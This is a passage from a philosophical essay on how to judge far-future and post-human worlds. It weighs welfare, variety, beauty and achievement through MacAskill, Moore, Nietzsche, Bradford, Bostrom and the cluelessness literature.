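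The ceiling also gives MacAskill a reason to refuse such gambles once ten times as much welfare could only mean more of what the world already has in abundance. Without a stopping point, a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare could always seem better than the present amount for certain. But someone who accepts that trade 50,000 times in a row has only about a 2 in 10^22 chance of winning every time.

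#### Distant lives

A drawback of MacAskill's view is that the value of a new life depends on what exists elsewhere. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) had criticised an earlier theory for making the value of adding a life depend on other lives that seem irrelevant. MacAskill replies that on his view, ancient Egyptians or distant aliens affect the value of our descendants only if their experiences are very similar. And if trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would be quite natural to prefer something new. Tobias Häberli, another commenter on the forum post, accepts that the effect is small in normal situations. But he points out that the repugnant conclusion also concerns enormous populations, so if a theory is designed to avoid it, its defenders can hardly dismiss objections that involve large numbers. We also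 can't find out what distant aliens experience.

If the universe is infinite and contains every kind of experience infinitely often, each kind already adds as much value as it can, and no good deed would improve the universe. MacAskill concedes that we may live in such a universe. He prefers to solve this problem with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that a good deed still makes an infinitely small improvement. That is enough to rank our options, but it seems a strange explanation of why feeding a hungry person is good.

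### More of the same agony

By default, the Saturation View treats bad experiences like good ones, so the more agony of one kind the world contains, the less additional agony of that kind matters. On the simple curve, the first unit adds 0.5 to the badness of the world. The hundredth adds about 0.0001, although it hurts just as much. All further agony of that kind, in any quantity, can add no more than 0.0099 in total. A new kind of pleasure with a welfare of only 0.02 adds 0.0196 to the goodness of the world. So on this view, torturing a trillion more people in a familiar way would improve the world if it gave one person a faint new kind of pleasure.

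Häberli objects that for the victim, torture is no less bad because similar torture has already occurred. In Forethought's draft, MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. He considers alternatives, and finds something wrong with each:

- Suffering could add up without limit while happiness stays capped. Then fanaticism returns. A billion galaxies of suffering for certain would be better than a far larger number of galaxies of bliss with an almost inconceivably small chance of a vast number of slightly bad lives.
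- Suffering could have a limit of its own, much further from zero than the limit on happiness. Cheap suffering would then occur only in extremely bad worlds, but some hell would be so large and varied that no heaven could make up for it. MacAskill isn't sure whether that is a problem.

He also argues that any theory that limits badness has a similar flaw when combined with maximising expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain enormous suffering already, and a plan would create one barely happy life if it is empty and a trillion miserable lives if it isn't. If badness has a limit and the existing suffering is close enough to it, the plan has positive expected value. This is correct, but it is at least as good a reason to distrust limits on badness as to accept that additional suffering can count for very little.

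Treating good and bad alike also implies that varied torments are worse than uniform ones. MacAskill imagines a Diverse Hell, in which everyone suffers a different torture, and a Uniform Hell, in which everyone suffers the worst of them. He weakly feels that Diverse Hell is worse, though its inhabitants suffer slightly less on average. A commenter, JKM, reversed the example of the wonderful moment. JKM would choose a slightly milder torture forever over alternating between it and the worst possible torture, simply because it involves less suffering.

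MacAskill responds that the theory could recognise many types of good experience but only one type of bad. Varied tortures would then be no worse than uniform ones. But unless the limit on badness also changed, additional suffering would matter even less, because every kind of pain would count towards the same limit and each person's agony would reduce the importance of everyone else's.

The argument for varied joys doesn't require discounting repeated suffering. A person can think that the trillionth copy of a joy adds little and that the trillionth torture is as bad as the first. Anyone who believes both has to accept that tiny chances of vast suffering might dominate their decisions. That is hard to live with, but it seems easier to believe than that a victim hardly matters because so many others have suffered in the same way.

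### Whether anyone can map the good experiences

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees that Variety is better but rejects MacAskill's reason for it. It holds that people find out what is valuable through variety. Wilhelm von Humboldt thought that people need a variety of situations to develop their powers. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit someone, so a society learns by permitting "experiments in living". A theorist who draws a map of all valuable experiences, with distances and limits, assumes the knowledge that those experiments are supposed to produce. MacAskill calls the parts of his map "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want".

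The essay also quotes Karl Popper's warning that we can't anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. This is a good reason not to decide now which ways of life are best, or to let anyone direct civilisation by such a judgment. But it doesn't settle what variety would be worth if people had tried every way of life and the best one was clear to everybody. If variety matters only for discovery, they would have no further use for it. Someone who would still regret a switch to Homogeneity thinks that variety has some other value, which the Cosmos Institute's argument can't explain.

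### Variety across lives and novelty over time

A world can have variety without novelty. This would be true of a thousand monks who each followed a different discipline but repeated the same day for the rest of their lives. By contrast, a thousand copies of one explorer on identical planets would each see something new every day, but they would all see the same things. If the Saturation View counts experiences, it makes no distinction between these kinds of repetition, because only the mix of experiences matters, whether one person has them in succession or many people have them at once.

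A commenter on *Population ethics and the value of variety* connects welfare and variety through a principle called "Live Every Life Once", under which a planner chooses as if she were going to live everyone's life, one after another. If she would want novelty across all those lives, she should want different people to have different experiences. But the principle can also favour sameness, since someone who wants to keep one religion all her life would prefer everyone to share it.

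Boredom is the usual reason for wanting novelty over time. *Should We Want to Die?* describes the essay that made the subject famous among philosophers, in which Bernard Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. She has lived for more than three hundred years and is chronically bored, though she still fears death. An engineer could presumably remove boredom from post-human successors, so the question is whether they would lose anything else with it.

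Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, thinks they would lose almost everything. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". His *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) explains how an efficient maximiser could end up like this. A gambler with a row of slot machines whose payouts are unknown should try several, work out which is best, and then pull that lever forever. An efficient maximiser likewise explores only until it has found the best option. Humans go on wanting something new, but in a particular way. We don't tire of breathing, and we don't think that recolouring a video game makes it a new game.

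Judging a future by its variety requires deciding what counts as new. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered himself to love carving table legs and has made more than 160,000 of them. Each leg is different, but he eventually stops learning anything from making them. Yudkowsky argues that worthwhile novelty requires new insight. As minds become more intelligent, they use up this novelty faster because they recognize sooner when two problems are essentially the same, but they can also understand problems that were previously beyond them. He argues on mathematical grounds that the supply is endless. For example, no single method can calculate, for every program length, the longest running time among the computer programs that eventually stop, so longer programs keep requiring new ideas. This shows that a growing mind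 need never run out of things to learn, but not that it would enjoy learning them.

#### Schmidhuber's definition of interestingness

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has given a mathematical account of a similar idea, for example in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2009). He wanted to explain curiosity, art and humour and to build machines that explore for themselves, not to rank possible futures. An observer who finds a regularity in some data can compress the data into fewer bits. Schmidhuber defines the interestingness of the data as the rate at which the number of bits needed to store it falls as the observer learns.

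Suppose someone studies three recordings, each 1,000 bits long, for four days. The table gives the number of bits she needs to store each one.

| Recording | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One short pattern, repeated | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A tune with unfamiliar rules | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 190 |

The noise never becomes interesting because there is nothing in it to learn, and the repeated pattern isn't interesting because she has already learned it. The tune saves her 400 bits on each of the second and third days but only 10 on the fourth, when she has begun to tire of it. How interesting something is therefore depends on the observer. A trained musician might have heard the tune's rules at once, and a small child might never hear them.

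Compression progress explains why a universe of random differences seems hardly better than a universe of copies. An observer would learn nothing from a world of random sensations, and nothing more from the copied-bliss world after seeing the first mind. But compression progress would be a poor goal on its own. A machine built only to maximize it could encrypt simple messages, delete the keys, and make progress each time it recovered a key, and it could repeat this forever without learning anything worth knowing.

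### New kinds of misery

Neither Yudkowsky's insights nor Schmidhuber's falling bit counts depend on whether the new thing is good. A doctor studying an unfamiliar disease may learn very quickly, and so may a torturer perfecting a technique. Natural selection has also produced many thousands of wasp species whose larvae eat other insects alive. If novelty alone made the world better, each of these species would improve it slightly. Some believers in plenitude accepted this and used it to explain why a good God would create predators.

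Novelty more plausibly adds value only to things that are already good. On this view, a new joy can be worth more than another copy of an old one, but a new form of despair is no better for being new. In practice it may well be worse, because nobody has a treatment or even a word for it. We therefore need to know how successors' experiences feel before we can count the strangeness of those experiences in their favour.

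Mixed cases are harder to judge. A successor might resemble a miserable composer whose music delights millions, but with a kind of grief and a kind of music that no human has ever known. The novelty of the music might make the world better, even though the novelty of the grief would add no value.

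## Beauty, struggle and achievement as measures of a good future

If millions of people enjoy a miserable composer's music, their enjoyment explains how the music makes the world better. Now suppose the score lies in a vault on a dead planet and nobody will ever read or play it. Some philosophers think such things can still add a little value to the world. If they are right, even the unconscious world might have some value.

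### Whether unseen beauty is worth anything

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick denied this. In *The Methods of Ethics* he wrote that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. He knew that an artist may work without thinking of the audience, and that a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. But he expected people who saw the alternatives clearly to agree that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only if they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human existence.

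Sidgwick chose the word "human" deliberately. He said that we can't take the existence of beings above the human as a practical end. He considered only two kinds of such beings: God, whose goodness we presumably can't increase, and other intelligences, about which there was then no scientific knowledge. Anyone who expects humans to have successors has to widen his formula, most naturally by replacing "human existence" with the existence of conscious beings in general.

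G. E. Moore, who had attended Sidgwick's lectures, replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asks the reader to imagine the most beautiful world possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in harmonious proportion, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived or ever could live in either. Moore thinks it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. He adds that if we could do no greater good, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

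Moore needs only one imaginable case in which a beautiful thing is better than an ugly one, apart from anyone's feelings, to show that Sidgwick's principle is false. He admits that in any real choice we would have to consider the effects on conscious beings, some of which would matter more than beauty, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it.

A defender of Sidgwick can question the thought experiment. Readers have to picture the two worlds to compare them, and picturing a heap of filth is disgusting. Their judgments may reflect how they would feel if they visited, but by definition neither world has visitors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore defined the beautiful as that which it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. If so, it is also unclear why beauty should improve a world that nobody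 can contemplate. Similarly, the fact that a meal would have tasted wonderful doesn't seem to make the world any better if nobody ever eats it.

Moore weakened this claim later in the same book, writing in the chapter *The Ideal* that the mere existence of beauty has value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of it. In *Ethics* (1912), he held that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness, and perhaps some pleasure as well.

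The difference between a negligible value and none could matter in a very large future. Suppose an unseen landscape is worth a millionth as much as an hour spent admiring one. If the machines of the unconscious world shape a billion landscapes, the total is worth 1,000 hours of admiration, which one person could reach within a year at three hours a day. If they shape 10^20 landscapes, the total is worth 10^14 hours, or about 12,000 hours per person now alive. So Moore's 1903 view could still favour an enormous empty universe over a small inhabited one, unless such tiny values don't add up. His 1912 view avoids this result. It also seems more plausible, because most of the earlier view's appeal comes from the imaginary visitor.

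### Beauty and the mind that sees it

Even if unseen beauty is worthless, beauty may matter a great deal once somebody sees it. Moore explained this with his principle of organic unities, on which a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose that admiration has a value of 2 by itself, a waterfall has a value of 0 by itself, and combining them adds 8. The whole, a person admiring a real waterfall, would then have a value of 10.

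The principle also let Moore answer one argument for hedonism. Sidgwick claimed that a world without pleasure would have no value, and concluded that pleasure was the only ultimate good. Moore could reply that even if pleasure were necessary for any value, knowledge or beauty might still greatly increase the value of a life that already contained some pleasure. By the same reasoning, a good future may need other things as well as happiness.

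Moore's analysis counts against the copied-bliss world. He imagines someone feeling the emotion that Beethoven's Fifth Symphony arouses without being conscious of the notes or how they fit together. He thinks this emotion alone has little value, if any. The copied-bliss minds seem to be in the same position, unless their delight is a response to something worth delighting in.

Moore also thinks it matters whether the beautiful thing exists. He imagines one person who spends eternity enjoying unreal scenery and the company of unreal but admirable people. He thinks a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one where the scenery and the friends existed, partly because the person's beliefs would be false. He has no such complaint about someone who enjoys a landscape she knows is imaginary. By this standard, an emulation can walk through a virtual forest without being deceived,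 although it might miss the extra value of admiring a real one. An emulation that loved its friends without knowing they were puppets would be a much sadder case.

The two great goods on Moore's list are the enjoyment of beauty and personal affection. He saw no separate value in creating beautiful things, or in achieving anything else, so a future could satisfy him even if people in it achieved very little. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had admired Moore's book as a young man, described its chief goods as states of contemplation that had little connection to what came before or after.

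### The world as a work of art

In *The Birth of Tragedy* (1872), Friedrich Nietzsche claimed that existence and the world are eternally justified only as an aesthetic phenomenon. His model was Greek tragedy, which turns terrible events into something an audience is glad to have seen. But he thought we are part of the work, and understand our significance about as well as soldiers painted on a canvas understand the battle.

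The British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead held in *Adventures of Ideas* (1933) that the purpose of the universe is to produce beauty. He used "beauty" to mean the way the elements of an experience fit together. He thought an experience is more beautiful when it brings strong contrasts into harmony than when it merely avoids conflict. He also thought a civilisation needs adventure and some discord to keep its vigour, because even perfection becomes tedious when repeated. Whitehead's view does not support Moore's empty world, because he located beauty inside experience. But he also believed that the simplest physical events involve a primitive kind of experience, so he would have doubted that a world without experience was possible.

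In *Star Maker* (1937), the British novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined a creator who works like an artist. The narrator has a vision of this Star Maker producing one universe after another, each more subtle than the last. When his first living creatures fight and feel pain, which he had apparently never conceived of, he watches with something close to glee. In another creation he makes creatures too weak to be good and condemns most of them to hell. He loves the creatures of our universe but does not pity them, because he thinks their distinctive worth lies in their limitations and that saving them from these would annihilate them. His final attitude to everything he has made is contemplation rather than sympathy, and the narrator worships him despite being horrified.

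#### Who pays for the spectacle

The main objection to all such views is that the spectator gets the pleasure while others suffer for it. Moore's principles strengthen this objection, although few philosophers have valued the enjoyment of beauty more highly. He held that enjoying someone's pain for its own sake is a further evil, so the Star Maker's glee would make matters worse. Pity for the sufferers would be good, but not good enough to outweigh their pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore held that the usual attempts to justify evil by the fine responses it makes possible fail to justify even the smallest evil in the world.

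Stapledon's narrator suggests two excuses for the Star Maker. The creatures may be only figments of his imagination, so that he torments nobody but himself, or he may be bound by logical limits that leave no other way to make half-awake minds. The first excuse fails if the creatures have experiences of their own. The second is hard to reconcile with what happens later in the novel, where the Star Maker achieves the same richness and harmony in many universes with far less suffering.

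Whitehead's God is more sympathetic. In *Process and Reality* (1929), Whitehead describes God as a fellow-sufferer who understands. This makes the spectator less callous, but it doesn't help the original sufferers, and it means that God suffers too.

A better reply is to let the sufferer judge whether her suffering was worthwhile. In *The Gay Science* (1882), Nietzsche asks how you would react if you were told that you must live your life again, exactly as it was, infinitely many times. If a woman who has had a hard life would welcome this, she is both the sufferer and the spectator. Nobody else has benefited from her pain, and it would be presumptuous to tell her that her suffering wasn't worthwhile.

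This is a good reply, but it gives up much of the original claim, because it justifies a life only to someone who affirms it. Anyone who would not live her life again can reject that justification. A gazelle being eaten by a lion can't look back on its life and affirm it, and neither can a child who dies of malaria at two. The test would also be easy to cheat with designed minds, since an engineer who can choose a mind's wishes could make it want to live its life again.

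### Three claims about struggle

Admirers of hard futures often say that struggle made us what we are. They may have any of three claims in mind:

- **The historical claim:** Struggle produced much of what we value.
- **The instrumental claim:** Our successors will need struggle to produce more of it.
- **The intrinsic claim:** Struggle is good in itself, whatever it produces.

Nietzsche makes the historical claim in section 225 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), though about suffering rather than struggle. He says that only "the discipline of great suffering" has produced all the elevations of humanity so far, and he credits it with our inventiveness, our bravery in misfortune and whatever depth the soul has.

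Nietzsche also values suffering as a means, and would rather see it increase than disappear. He says each of us is both a creature and a creator. The creature is raw material that has to be "bruised, forged, stretched", and the creator shapes it. He thinks ordinary sympathy is pity for the creature, and that it prevents the creator from making anything of it.

The passage doesn't contain the intrinsic claim. In it, Nietzsche scorns every philosophy that measures the worth of things by pleasure and pain. He regards both as secondary, so he can hardly think pain is what makes a life worthwhile. He comes closer to the intrinsic claim elsewhere. Bernard Reginster argues in *The Affirmation of Life* (2006) that Nietzsche placed a high value on overcoming resistance. Someone who values this must want there to be resistance, and so must welcome some struggle as part of the good rather than accept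 it only as a means to the good.

The British philosopher Nick Land makes the historical claim about evolution. He writes in his essay "Hell-Baked" that "everything of value has been built in Hell", by which he means natural selection. Our intelligence exists because enormous numbers of less successful creatures died or failed to breed. He also makes the instrumental claim, because he thinks that mercy relaxes this pressure and that creatures then degenerate. But he doesn't need to claim that the carnage is good in itself. He prizes intelligence that keeps increasing, and has contempt for the idea that it should serve human needs.

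Land and Nietzsche describe different processes. In Nietzsche's, the person who suffers is also the person who grows. In Land's, selection improves a population by discarding many of its members, without benefiting them. Lions may have made gazelles faster over the generations, but the gazelles they caught gained nothing. "Hell" is also an exaggeration, since evolution has often favored cooperation and parental care as well as killing.

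#### From the past to the future

The historical claim can be true even if the instrumental claim is false, because the way something first came about may not be the only way to get more of it. The surgeon Harold Gillies developed many techniques of modern plastic surgery by treating soldiers with facial injuries during the First World War, but surgeons now learn and improve those techniques without a war. Likewise, natural selection took hundreds of millions of years of early deaths to produce a brain that could do mathematics, but mathematicians can now prove new theorems without more such deaths.

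It is also hard to tell how much suffering has contributed, because the people it helped are much easier to see than the people it held back. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan grew up poor in southern India and died at 32 after years of illness. Hardship seems more likely to have deprived us of several decades of his work than to have formed his genius. Felix Mendelssohn, who grew up in a rich and devoted family, wrote his Octet at 16. A follower of Nietzsche might answer that Mendelssohn must have worked extremely hard. That is true, but if effort produces great things, we no longer have a reason to think great suffering is needed.

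Land could make a stronger version of the instrumental claim by arguing that without selection nothing corrects a civilisation's mistakes, so its abilities will decay even if everyone tries hard. This is a real danger for any system that is never tested, but a test doesn't need to kill whoever fails it. Engineers discard bad designs, and scientists discard theories that make false predictions, usually without harm to the people who proposed them. A civilisation that uses gentler tests might not survive rivals that use harsher ones, but that wouldn't make the harsher tests good.

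#### From usefulness to intrinsic value

The intrinsic claim doesn't follow from either of the others. Chemotherapy cures some cancers, but nobody thinks a world with more chemotherapy and the same amount of health would be better.

To test whether struggle is good in itself, we have to remove what it produces, just as Moore removed the spectators. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a boulder uphill for ever, and it always rolls back. He struggles as much as anyone. If his labour has no value, then struggle isn't good in itself, although it might still add to the value of a success. And if all struggle were good, a universe of power-maximisers at war would be nearly ideal.

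Someone can also accept the intrinsic claim and reject the historical one. A mountaineer may think hard climbs are worth doing for their own sake while doubting that hardship has ever improved anyone's character.

### Difficulty without misery

Perhaps people admire struggle for its difficulty. Gwen Bradford develops this idea in *Achievement* (2015). On her account, an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the person brings about competently, with some understanding of how her actions lead to it. Someone who wins a lottery or stumbles on a cure hasn't achieved anything in this sense.

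Bradford argues that activities are difficult because they require effort. In her view, the will is one of the characteristic human capacities whose exercise is good in itself, and difficult activities exercise it a great deal. An achievement can therefore be valuable even if its product is not. For example, a climber who reaches a summit and immediately starts down again has achieved something, even if her reaching it was of no use to anyone.

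What counts as an achievement varies from person to person because different people find different things difficult. Walking across a room may be a great achievement for a man recovering from a stroke. A theorem that took a human ten years to prove might take a successor a second, and the successor would achieve little by proving it. Its greater ability would lead to greater achievements only if it went on to harder problems. A worker in the toil world who checks simple forms for twelve hours may be exhausted, but he achieves little because the work is tedious rather than difficult.

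Effort can be unpleasant, but this account doesn't require misery. A chess player may be straining as hard as she can and loving it.

#### Games in utopia

If machines did everything useful, people could still set themselves challenges. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules against this because she wants the activity that the rules make possible.

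Suits then imagined a utopia in which people can have anything they want without working for it. He argued that they would have nothing left to do except play games. A man who loved carpentry could build houses that nobody needed. A scientist could refuse to look up answers already stored in computers.

He also saw why this might not satisfy people. The Grasshopper, his main character, has a vision in which people vanish when he convinces them that their lives have been only games. A doctor who looks for a cure wants the patients to recover, and an invented disease would be a poor substitute. But this shows only that some people want to be needed, not that anyone should preserve real diseases to give doctors work.

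Yudkowsky's essay *High Challenge* (2008) also starts from games. Nobody would enjoy a computer game with nothing but a button for winning. Players want a game to be hard in an interesting way, and resent the parts that are merely tedious. He suggests that we should hope for something similar from work, so that people in a better future have more interesting challenges instead of none. The toil world fits this hope badly, because its employers would want whatever produces the most output and would have no reason to replace a tedious task with an interesting one unless the interest made workers more productive.

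Bostrom takes the problem further in *Deep Utopia* (2024) by considering a civilisation in which machines can do every practical task better than people, and people can alter their own minds as they please. People would lose more than their jobs. There would be no practical need to exercise if a drug kept you fit, or to study if you could add knowledge directly to your brain. Even parents might wonder whether a robot would bring up their children better.

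Bostrom offers five defences against the conclusion that such lives would be empty:

- Pleasure: people could feel far better than anyone does now.
- The texture of experience: they could spend their time appreciating beauty, truth and other things that deserve attention.
- Activities for their own sake: they could do things actively instead of only receiving impressions.
- Artificial purposes: they could take on goals, as players do, in order to have something to strive for.
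- Cultural and social purposes: traditions and relationships could give them goals that machines can't achieve for them.

The last defence is a better reply to the doctor's complaint than games are. If a man has promised his dying mother that he will tend her garden himself, a robot can't keep the promise for him, however well it gardens. Such purposes are real and don't depend on scarcity. But there may not be enough of them to fill a very long life, and a civilisation that can edit its wishes could also remove its attachment to promises and traditions.

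#### Whether achievement needs danger

One might object that a challenge without real danger is only a pretence, and danger can add something to an achievement. In 2017 Alex Honnold climbed El Capitan, a granite wall about 900 metres high in California, without a rope. Climbers who follow the same route with a rope use the same holds and face most of the same difficulty, but Honnold also had to control his fear of falling to his death. However, he chose that danger after practising the route with ropes, while the losers who die in the contest world may not have chosen the danger they faced.

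Failure is harder to eliminate than death, because success usually means little in a task that nobody could fail. Failing at something one cares about usually hurts, so a future rich in achievement would contain a good deal of disappointment. With human feelings, that would mean some suffering. A successor with feelings like those Pearce proposes might lose a race after centuries of work and feel much less delighted than the winner, but still feel quite well. Such a successor could probably still care about the race if it had organised its whole life around winning and would do anything honest to win the next one, though some people will deny this.

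### Verdicts on the four worlds

The measures give different verdicts on the four imagined worlds:

| World | Welfare | Variety | Beauty or achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toil | Good or bad, depending on how the work feels | Low, because most workers are copies of about a thousand people | Some where the work is difficult, little where it is routine |
| Copied bliss | Excellent for hedonists and most desire theorists, poor for most list theorists | Almost none | No achievement, and perhaps nothing beautiful to enjoy |
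| Contest | Good or bad, depending on whether joy outweighs grief | High | High |
| Unconscious | None, unless welfare is possible without consciousness | Many structures, but no experiences | Little or none, unless unseen beauty or effortless discovery counts |

All three measures count against a world of miserable, routine work and in favour of a world of contests with much more joy than grief. A hedonist would still think it better to use the resources to make copies of blissful experiences.

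The unconscious world scores low on most versions of the three measures. Its machines prove theorems, but it is unclear whether a machine that feels nothing can exert effort in the sense Bradford values. The world scores higher if unseen beauty has value, as Moore held in 1903, or if growing intelligence is valuable for its own sake, as Land holds. Someone who judges a "worthy successor" only by its creative power might also approve of this world.

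The measures conflict most sharply over a world of copied bliss and a contest world with more grief than joy. A hedonist ranks copied bliss near the top and the sorrowful contest below an empty universe. Someone who cares only about variety and achievement reverses the order. More facts wouldn't settle this dispute, because both sides can agree about everything that happens in the two worlds.

### Combining the measures

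Most people care about more than one of these things, so they need a way to combine them. One way is to count a measure only for its effect on another, as Sidgwick did with beauty and knowledge. A hedonist can value the contest world's symphonies for the pleasure they give and its variety for the discoveries it leads to. This keeps the theory simple, but copied bliss then ranks higher whenever producing pleasure directly takes fewer resources.

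A list theorist can instead include achievement in welfare, so that anyone who achieves something is to that extent better off. Much of the conflict between the two measures then becomes a question about how much pain a person's achievements are worth to that person, and it seems right to weigh them within each life. But this approach cannot include values that depend on the pattern of a whole population, such as variety, which the Saturation View counts as good.

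Another way is to weigh the measures against each other. Suppose copied bliss scores 100 for welfare and 0 for everything else, while a contest world with slightly more grief than joy scores −20 for welfare and 90 for variety and achievement together. If welfare has weight w and the rest has weight 1 − w, copied bliss is worth 100w and the contest world is worth −20w + 90(1 − w). The two are equal when w is about 0.43, so someone should choose copied bliss if they give welfare more weight than that, and the contest world if they give it less.

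Weighing welfare against achievement reflects how people often think, but nobody has a principled way to choose the weights, or even to say what a score of 90 for achievement means. It also lets enough achievement make up for any amount of misery. If the contest world's welfare fell to −100 and w were 0.3, the contest would be worth −30 + 63 = 33 and copied bliss would be worth 30. The contest world would still rank higher, despite being as miserable as the other was happy. The creatures in Stapledon's Star Maker would have reason to object to such a ranking, even if their creator could accept it.

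The remaining way is to set a minimum level of welfare. A future has to be good enough for those who live in it, and variety, beauty and achievement then determine the ranking of the futures that pass. If the minimum is a total welfare of zero, the contest world fails at −20, however magnificent it is. At +1 it would pass and could rank above copied bliss.

A floor on the total is too weak, however, because the happiness of a majority could make up for the torture of a few. Applying the floor to each individual instead is too strict if it requires that no life ever turn out badly. In a future of 10^15 lives, a failure rate of one in a billion would still leave a million bad lives, so the rule would forbid almost any large civilisation, and would have forbidden human history too.

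A more workable floor would forbid people to pursue beauty, variety or achievement by creating lives they expected to be bad, or to leave a mind in a bad state because its struggle was productive or interesting. Anyone who fell below the floor by accident would have a claim to help, or at least to a way out. This seems the most defensible of the three approaches. It leaves room for dangerous climbs and centuries of difficult work, and it gives the final say to whoever suffers, as the best reply on behalf of the tragic view also did.

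The rule has drawbacks. An enormous good might sometimes require a few terrible lives, and some people will think it timid to refuse. Someone would also have to speak for animals and for minds that can't report how they feel. And a civilisation that uses resources to keep everyone above the floor may lose ground to one that doesn't, so the rule might last only where somebody has the power to enforce it.

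## Whether the far future can be judged from the present

It was easy to compare the four imagined worlds because their descriptions stipulated what happens in them. Nobody can describe the real far future like that. Anyone who wants to judge it from here faces three separate obstacles:

- Prediction: we can't foresee what will happen, or how our own actions will affect it.
- Understanding: we may be unable to grasp what a successor's life is like, even from a full description.
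- Authority: our values may not be the right ones to judge it by.

A couple planning an outdoor wedding can't predict whether it will rain, but they know that rain would be bad. People can also know what a future would be like and still disagree about whether it would be good, as in the dispute over the contest world, which more facts wouldn't settle.

### Prediction

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. About two thousand years later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. *The Cluelessness Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, replaces the bandit with a doctor who saves the woman's life.

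Lenman argues against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarize his argument. Many of our acts affect who will be born, and so affect everything those people and their descendants do. We can foresee only a tiny fraction of these consequences. If consequentialism were true, we could therefore hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false, because we can tell that he did.

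Even trivial acts affect the far future. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), describes someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children they conceive. An act affects more people with each generation, although some philosophers have hoped that remote effects die away like ripples on a pond. Random effects also don't fully cancel out, though others have hoped that the good and bad ones would. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to make the world better or worse by 1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero.

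Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another. But we can still compare their expected values. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1, and the unforeseeable effects of helping are equally likely to be 1,000 better or 1,000 worse than those of walking on. Helping then turns out either 1,001 better or 999 worse, so it has only a 50% chance of being the better act, but its expected value is higher by 1.

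This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. Lenman rejects the principle because its answers depend on how we list the possibilities, as they do when we divide futures into good and bad. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version. A restricted one can still apply to helping the old lady, since for every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on does. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that we can't defend the principle independently but can't do without it in practical reasoning.

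Lenman also thinks that the visible reasons would be very weak even if we granted the principle. He compares them to the reason generals would have to reject one of two plans for the D-Day landings if it would break a dog's leg. The reply in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes is that a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. This seems right, because if the generals had nothing else to go on, they should spare the dog. Dorsey's *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012) adds that not knowing the consequences should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in a world outside their minds.

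#### When the reasons don't balance

Greaves thinks cases with real evidence on both sides pose a harder problem. A charity that hands out bed nets prevents children from dying of malaria. Saving them also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Outside money for health care might also make citizens less likely to demand care from their governments. Unlike the stories about the old lady, these considerations don't mirror each other, so we aren't entitled to assume that they cancel out.

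Most choices about post-human futures seem to be of this harder kind. For example, suppose a donor could speed up research on emulation. Her money might bring long and happy lives sooner, or it might bring the toil world before there are laws to protect its workers. She has reasons to expect each outcome, but no agreed way to weigh those reasons.

Greaves explores the idea that such a person should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose faster research is worth 10 if it goes well and −10 if it goes badly, and the donor's evidence supports any probability of success from 40% to 70%. The expected value of paying for it then ranges from −2 to 4. One rule allows an act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so she may give or refuse. A stricter rule allows an act only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range. This rule forbids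 both giving and refusing, so she can't follow it.

Greaves takes seriously the simpler reply that the donor should settle on a probability and act on it. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) avoids ranges of probability but still thinks orthodox decision theory can't handle the problem.

The donor doesn't know which world her money will lead to, but she may be quite sure which of the two is better. Lenman's own example depends on such knowledge, because we can see the bandit's mercy as a disaster only if we already know that the Holocaust was terrible. Cluelessness makes it hard to choose between actions, but it is no reason to doubt our ranking of the worlds they might lead to.

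### Understanding

A different argument does give a reason to doubt the ranking. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks the reader to imagine a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they tell you that it's wonderful and that a human can't understand what it's like. Paul argues that you can't make this choice rationally in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how good it would be for you. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and becoming one may also change what you care about. She thinks having a first child is a real-life choice of this kind.

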